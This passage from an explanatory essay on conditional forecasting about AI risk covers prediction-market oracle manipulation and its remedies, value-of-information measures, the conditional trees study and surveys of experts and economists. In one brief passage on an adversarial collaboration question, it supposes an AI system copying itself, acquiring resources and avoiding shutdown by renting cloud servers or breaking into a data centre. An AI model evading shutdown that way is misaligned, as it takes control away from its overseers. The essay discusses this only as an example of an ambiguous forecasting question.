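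They compared this requirement with the tokens that UMA's voters held. In 24 of the roughly 3,000 disputed markets with usable data, the requirement exceeded all of the available stake. Another weakness of UMA is that a majority that votes for a false answer keeps its tokens. The main deterrent is that an obvious fraud could reduce the tokens' value, but Rahman and colleagues point out that this would also make the next attack cheaper.

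The proposed remedy works like UMA until someone challenges an answer. Then it takes three steps.

1. The system estimates how much a false ruling could earn. The vote goes ahead only if voters commit enough stake.
2. The vote settles the market immediately, but the winning voters' stake stays locked for a period. The simulations use 48 hours.
3. During that time anyone can post a deposit and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the answer was false, the voters who supported it lose their stake, which compensates the traders they harmed. The ruling itself stands.

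The calculation has to allow for voters who back several markets with the same stake. Suppose $1 million of stake backs two markets, each of which would pay $650,000 for a false ruling. Either market alone is safe, but voters with 65% of the stake could corrupt both, gaining $1.3 million and losing only $650,000. The system therefore limits how much each voter's stake can back across all markets.

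Voters also need a reason to check the evidence. If checking costs each voter an average of $1, rewards of about $120 or less would be enough for 99% of the markets that the system could accept. If it costs $4, that limit rises to about $480. Both amounts are below the $750 deposit that UMA usually requires from someone who proposes an answer.

The proof that manipulation doesn't pay assumes that someone appeals every false ruling, that the reviewer always decides correctly, and that each question has a correct answer. Liu and colleagues accept that the last assumption fails for ambiguous markets, and cite the dispute over whether Zelenskyy wore a suit. A reviewer can punish voters for saying that Ukraine signed a deal when it hadn't, but not for choosing one of two reasonable readings of "AI law". The risk of losing their stake can therefore deter voters from lying about a disputed condition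 only once the wording makes clear what the condition means.

Conditional markets also raise the possible gain from a false ruling. If 50 markets depend on whether an AI law passed, and a false ruling on that condition could earn $200,000 in each, the total gain is $10 million and the required stake is $15.4 million. A trader can also benefit from a false ruling without winning a bet. Someone who paid $0.70 for "accident if no law passes" loses that money if there is no law and no accident, but gets it back if the trader can persuade voters that a law did pass.

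Other defences change how people vote. Rahman and colleagues favour secret ballots, randomly chosen panels, and appeals to larger panels at higher fees. UMA already hides votes until voters reveal them, but a large holder can still announce its vote in advance. Random panels make it harder to know whom to bribe, but large holders may still control them. If the five largest accounts acted together with 45.6% of the tokens, they would fall short of the 65% threshold in a full vote. But if 11 panel seats were drawn in proportion to tokens and a simple majority decided, they would control the panel about 38% of the time. They would control a 101-seat appeal panel about 19% of the time.

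### Platforms that pay only in reputation

On a platform such as Metaculus, forecasters risk points instead of money. The AI company's employees could all report a high chance of an accident given the law, and they would risk only bad scores on accounts they don't care about, or nothing if the condition fails. Nobody can profit by betting against them, so Hanson's argument about attracting informed traders is much weaker here.

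Such platforms have the advantage that wealth can't directly buy influence over the forecast. If a platform publishes the median of 100 forecasts and 20 come from fake accounts that all answer 99%, the median moves only to about the 63rd percentile of the honest forecasts. That could still be a large change where honest forecasters disagree, as they often do about AI. Counting only accounts with a record on settled questions would make fake ones slower and more expensive to create. The platform can also ask forecasters to declare their employers and stakes, and show how the median changes when it excludes those with a stake.

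To counter last-minute changes, the platform can take the official forecast at a random time, as the American Civics Exchange did. It can also publish each forecast's history, so that readers notice a sudden jump before a vote in Congress. It could also show forecasts from other platforms next to its own, since markets with an outside estimate resisted manipulation better in the field experiment on Manifold.

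The stake calculation also applies to rulings on these platforms, except that resolvers risk their job or reputation. An anonymous volunteer has little to lose and so shouldn't decide alone whether a bill worth $50 million to somebody was an AI law. The platform can choose named resolvers before the question opens, exclude anyone who forecasts on it or has a stake in the bill, and require the resolvers to publish their reasons. It can also let forecasters appeal to a second panel with different members. Unlike the reviewer in Liu and colleagues' design, that panel can reverse the ruling, because the platform can recalculate points more easily than it can recover money it has paid out.

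## How much information conditional forecasts carry

A conditional forecast may carry little information even when nobody manipulates it or disputes the ruling, because some conditions have hardly any bearing on the outcome. Researchers can measure how much a condition bears on the outcome before either the condition or the outcome is resolved, and they have used this measure to look for better questions about AI. They know much less about whether conditional forecasts are accurate.

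### The value of information

In the original example of 100 futures, the chance that Congress passes no AI law is 60%. The chance of an accident is 70% without a law, 30% with one, and 54% overall. A forecaster who reports 54% can expect a log score of −0.690. If they first learned what Congress had done, they would report 70% or 30%, and could expect −0.611 either way. The improvement of 0.079 is the value of information.

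McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use this measure. With C for the condition and Y for the outcome, the formula is

value = P(C) × D(P(Y given C), P(Y)) + P(not C) × D(P(Y given not C), P(Y))

where

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is what a forecaster gains on average by reporting p instead of q when p is the true probability. In the example, the gain is 0.053 from learning that there is no law and 0.118 from learning that there is one. Weighting these by 60% and 40% gives an average of 0.079.

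Learning whether the accident happens would give the maximum gain, 0.690, and this condition offers about 11% of that. McCaslin and colleagues report the percentage because people who are already nearly certain have little to gain in absolute terms.

The measure doesn't depend on what causes what, so a selection effect doesn't lower a condition's score. If Congress would pass a law only after alarming incidents, the law's passage can be informative because it implies that those incidents happened.

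Errors in the ruling reduce the value of the information. Suppose the resolver rules wrongly one time in five, whether or not there is a law and whether or not an accident follows. A ruling of "no law" would then justify a forecast of only 64%, and a ruling of "law" would justify one of 41%. The value of the information falls from 0.079 to 0.027, a loss of about two-thirds.

### Dramatic but unlikely conditions

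People asked for warning signs tend to suggest dramatic events, but anyone is unlikely to learn much from an event that almost certainly won't happen. The table compares the AI law with two other invented conditions, for a forecaster whose initial forecast is 54%.

| Condition | Chance | Forecast if met | Forecast if not met | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes no AI law | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0.079 |
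| AI agents shut down a national power grid for a month | 0.1% | 99% | 54% | 0.0006 |
| A certain senator keeps their seat | 50% | 55.7% | 52.3% | 0.0006 |

The power cut would nearly settle the question, but its probability is only 1 in 1,000. In expectation, it is no more informative than a Senate race that moves the forecast by less than two percentage points.

The more likely a condition is, the less it can raise the probability of an outcome. The probability of an outcome given a condition can't exceed P(outcome) / P(condition), so if an outcome has a 1% chance, a condition with a 50% chance can at most double that to 2%.

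An unlikely condition can still be informative when the outcome is just as unlikely. One forecaster in McCaslin and colleagues' study gave human extinction from AI a 0.1% chance, but a 10% chance if AI systems first locked large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts or elections. The forecaster gave that condition only a 0.5% chance, but the condition still offered 25% of the maximum value because it accounted for half of the forecaster's estimated extinction risk. The absolute value was only about 0.002, since the forecaster was already almost sure that AI wouldn't cause extinction.

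### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to find events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees described events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate, usually upwards. A team of writers then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

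Eight skilled forecasters, who on average gave extinction a 0.25% chance, spent about a minute on each question. They later spent longer on 13 of these questions and on ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. These are the three highest-rated questions from each source.

| Question | Source | Average share of the maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and experts find the world's response ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% |
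| AI systems lock many people out of their assets, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a particular version of the Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
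| Researchers emulate a brain | Platforms | 0.23% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for a real difference was weaker (p = .10).

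The comparison favours the interviews, because the researchers chose most of the 13 questions partly for their high value in the quick first round, but chose the platforms' questions for their popularity. Platforms also list many questions that people find interesting in themselves. The result therefore supports the whole process of interviewing, writing and screening, but doesn't show that a typical expert's suggestion beats a typical platform question by a factor of nine. The screening was also unreliable, since it rejected a question that the researchers added back for a follow-up survey and that later came first.

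The averages also depend heavily on single answers. One forecaster got 25% of the maximum from the 2030 question about AI lockouts, which accounts for most of that question's 3.55% average. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that one forecaster's answer, the ninefold advantage would fall to roughly sixfold.

A question's value of information depends on the forecaster's beliefs. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI and who, on average, gave extinction a 17% chance. The most informative question for these experts was whether the world would still have no aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070. Its value of information was 14.7% of the maximum for them, but only 0.4% for the superforecasters. A platform that ranks its questions by value of information should therefore say whose beliefs it used.

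The more informative questions also look harder to resolve. To settle the top-rated one, somebody would have to decide whether any human intended the deaths, and a panel would have to judge the world's response. The ratings don't account for incorrect rulings, and as the AI law example showed, a moderate error rate can remove most of a question's value.

Finally, the forecasters' beliefs changed for reasons the questions didn't capture. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of them roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. None of the questions was due to resolve in that time. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either the news or thinking through scenarios may have changed their minds.

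### Questions that could close a disagreement

The same eight forecasters had taken part in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

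Participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

Simple arithmetic shows why such questions are hard to find. Suppose two forecasters hold these views on the AI law.

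| | Chance of no law | Accident given no law | Accident given a law | Accident overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 75% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Second forecaster | 25% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

The two forecasters start 40 points apart and will be 20 points apart once they know whether Congress passed a law. The gap shrinks either way because they disagree about how likely a law is. Each person's overall forecast is the average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance they give a law. If they agreed on that chance, the gap could shrink in one case only by growing in the other, and on average it would still be at least 40 points.

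A question can therefore be expected to close the gap between two sides only if they make different predictions about the condition. The worried group and the sceptics seem to have disagreed mainly about what would happen after 2030, so no question that resolved by then could close much of their gap.

A disputed condition can even push people's forecasts further apart. Suppose Congress passes the defence bill with a few pages on AI, and each forecaster decides that this is the outcome they had expected. The first concludes that there is no AI law and moves to 70%, while the second concludes that there is one and moves to 10%, leaving them 60 points apart. The collaboration's question has a similar weakness, because an AI might "avoid being shut down" by renting servers from several cloud companies or by breaking into a secure data centre, which is much harder.

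### Whose forecast rose to 18%?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The report adds that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. It doesn't specify which group gave these estimates, and 18% would be a decrease from the experts' median of 20%.

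The original write-up by METR (2025), which ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives 18% as the median of the ten superforecasters. The eight experts' forecast hardly changed, rising from 20% to 20.5%. A policymaker who took 18% as the view of both groups would wrongly conclude that the condition had changed the experts' minds too.

METR concludes that seeing whether AI can match people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. If AI outperforms the researchers, the gap between the superforecasters and the experts shrinks from 12 points to 2.5. But if it doesn't, the gap should grow, because the superforecasters should drop below 8% while the experts stay near 20%. (Medians follow this arithmetic only roughly.) Unless the two groups disagree about how likely AI is to succeed, they shouldn't expect the result to bring them closer.

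Another condition in the pilot was that AI would score above the human level on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks. Both groups thought they would learn little about acceleration from this, because many of them already expected it to happen by 2027.

Some participants seem to have understood the study's terms differently. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration would mean artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split. The groups remained far apart when asked how likely extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, would be after such an acceleration. Part of that gap may exist because they imagined different accelerations. The study had only 18 participants, and METR calls the results suggestive.

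### Disagreeing about AI or about economics

In the survey of economists mentioned earlier, Karger and colleagues used conditional forecasts to find out what people disagreed about. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave the probability that AI progress by 2030 would best match each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid). They then forecast the US economy both unconditionally and given each scenario.

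On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%, which leaves 39% for the slow one. Their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year overall, and 3.5% in 2050 if progress to 2030 is rapid. One extra percentage point a year would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger. But their typical 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario was 1% to 7%, so learning that progress had been rapid would leave most of their uncertainty in place.

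Conditional forecasts can separate two reasons for disagreeing about growth, as three imaginary economists show.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Growth overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 4% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Ben | 40% | 4% | 2% | 2.8% |
| Carla | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2.8% |

Ana disagrees with Ben only about AI, and with Carla only about what AI would do to the economy. Ben and Carla have the same overall forecast, but an ordinary survey would not show that their reasons are entirely different.

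A variance decomposition divides the spread of forecasts across a whole sample into parts with different sources. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, as with Ana and Carla, and less from beliefs about the pace of AI progress. This contradicts Cunningham's (2025) argument that the pace of progress is the main source.

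That conclusion depends on respondents having the same scenarios in mind. Like the expert panel's version, the rapid scenario combines advances in software with advances in robots. Suppose Carla pictures robots in every factory, and Ana pictures excellent software but clumsy robots. They could agree about economics and still forecast growth rates of 10% and 4%. The decomposition would count the difference as a disagreement about AI's economic effects, even though they differ only over what "rapid" means.

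A related problem is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the long-run forecasts are for 2050. If Carla expects AI to keep improving quickly after 2030 and Ana expects it to stall, they disagree about AI progress, but this too would count as disagreement about economic effects. The survey's result may still be right, but it probably overstates how much of the dispute is about economics.

A follow-up survey could check this by asking respondents to describe the rapid world they had imagined, or by giving them narrower conditions, such as the price and abilities of a household robot in 2040. If their forecasts were much closer together under the narrower conditions, the original disagreement would have been largely about what the scenario meant.

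### Are conditional forecasts accurate?

A condition can seem informative only because forecasters are wrong about how it relates to the outcome. Value of information can't be used to detect this error, since it is calculated entirely from the forecasters' own beliefs. McCaslin and colleagues say that nobody knows whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate, and that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for them. The forecasters in their study often struggled at first to give logically consistent answers.

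One of the few published checks on conditional forecasts comes from the 1996 US presidential election. Early that year, before the Republicans had chosen a nominee, the Iowa Electronic Markets sold a pair of contracts for each possible nominee, one on Bill Clinton and one on the Republican. If that Republican was nominated, each contract paid in proportion to its candidate's share of the vote. Otherwise, both paid nothing. Suppose the Clinton and Dole contracts in the Bob Dole pair cost 42 and 38 cents. Their sum implies an 80% chance that Dole would be nominated, and dividing 42 by 80 gives a forecast of 52.5% of the vote for Clinton if he was.

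*Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) reports that from 4 February to 13 March the market's average forecast was that Clinton would beat Dole by 5.2 percentage points. Clinton won in November by 9.2 points of the two-party vote. The forecast had the right winner eight months ahead and was about two points too low on Clinton's share of the vote.

That is a decent forecast, but it is the only one the election tested. The market also implied that other Republicans would do better than Dole, beating Clinton by 0.9 points on average, and nobody can check this because the party didn't nominate them. Those forecasts were also volatile, and only about 9,000 contracts changed hands in the whole period. Berg and Rietz nevertheless conclude that the Republicans could have used the market to find a stronger candidate. Their conclusion relies on the untested forecasts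 as well as the one for Dole. Selection effects may also have made the other candidates look stronger than they were, since any of them would have needed a surge of support to win the nomination.

Berg and Rietz's evidence that Colin Powell would have been a strong candidate is more indirect. As the price of a contract on Powell's nomination rose in the autumn of 1995, Clinton's estimated chance of winning the election fell, and it jumped when Powell announced on 8 November that he wouldn't run. Their fitted line puts Clinton's chance at about 45% if Powell had no chance of being nominated and 41% if Powell was certain to be. Comparing two ordinary markets this way gives a rough conditional forecast without a conditional market, but nobody can check this one either.

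Metaculus should have better data from its Conditional Cup, which ended in December 2024 and was planned to have about 60 pairs, but no analysis of the forecasts' accuracy seems to have been published. The sample would also be small. If forecasters had correctly given a 30% probability in all of 60 scored forecasts, the share of outcomes that happened would still typically differ from 30% by about six percentage points by chance. The test could detect only large errors, and few of the pairs would have been about AI.

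Checks of a platform's overall accuracy don't show how accurate its conditional forecasts are. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares the prices of resolved Manifold markets with their results, but it leaves out markets that resolved N/A. This excludes conditional markets whose condition failed, and any whose condition was met are mixed in with ordinary markets. A platform would have to publish the results of conditional markets separately and compare them with those of ordinary questions on similar topics and time scales.

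Researchers can't yet use the recent AI surveys to judge how much information conditional forecasts carry, because most of the surveys' conditions and outcomes won't resolve before 2030. They could learn sooner from conditions that resolve within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute has already tried conditional trees on baseball games.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest another test that doesn't require waiting for the outcome. Once a condition settles, researchers can ask the same people for a new forecast and compare it with their earlier conditional forecast. Someone who gave an accident a 70% chance if Congress passed no law should forecast about 70% when the deadline passes without one. Other news will have raised some forecasts and lowered others, so the test needs many forecasters and many conditions. If the new forecasts averaged 60% instead of 70%, the forecasters would have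 misjudged how much the condition would change their minds, and the value of information calculated from their earlier answers would be wrong too.
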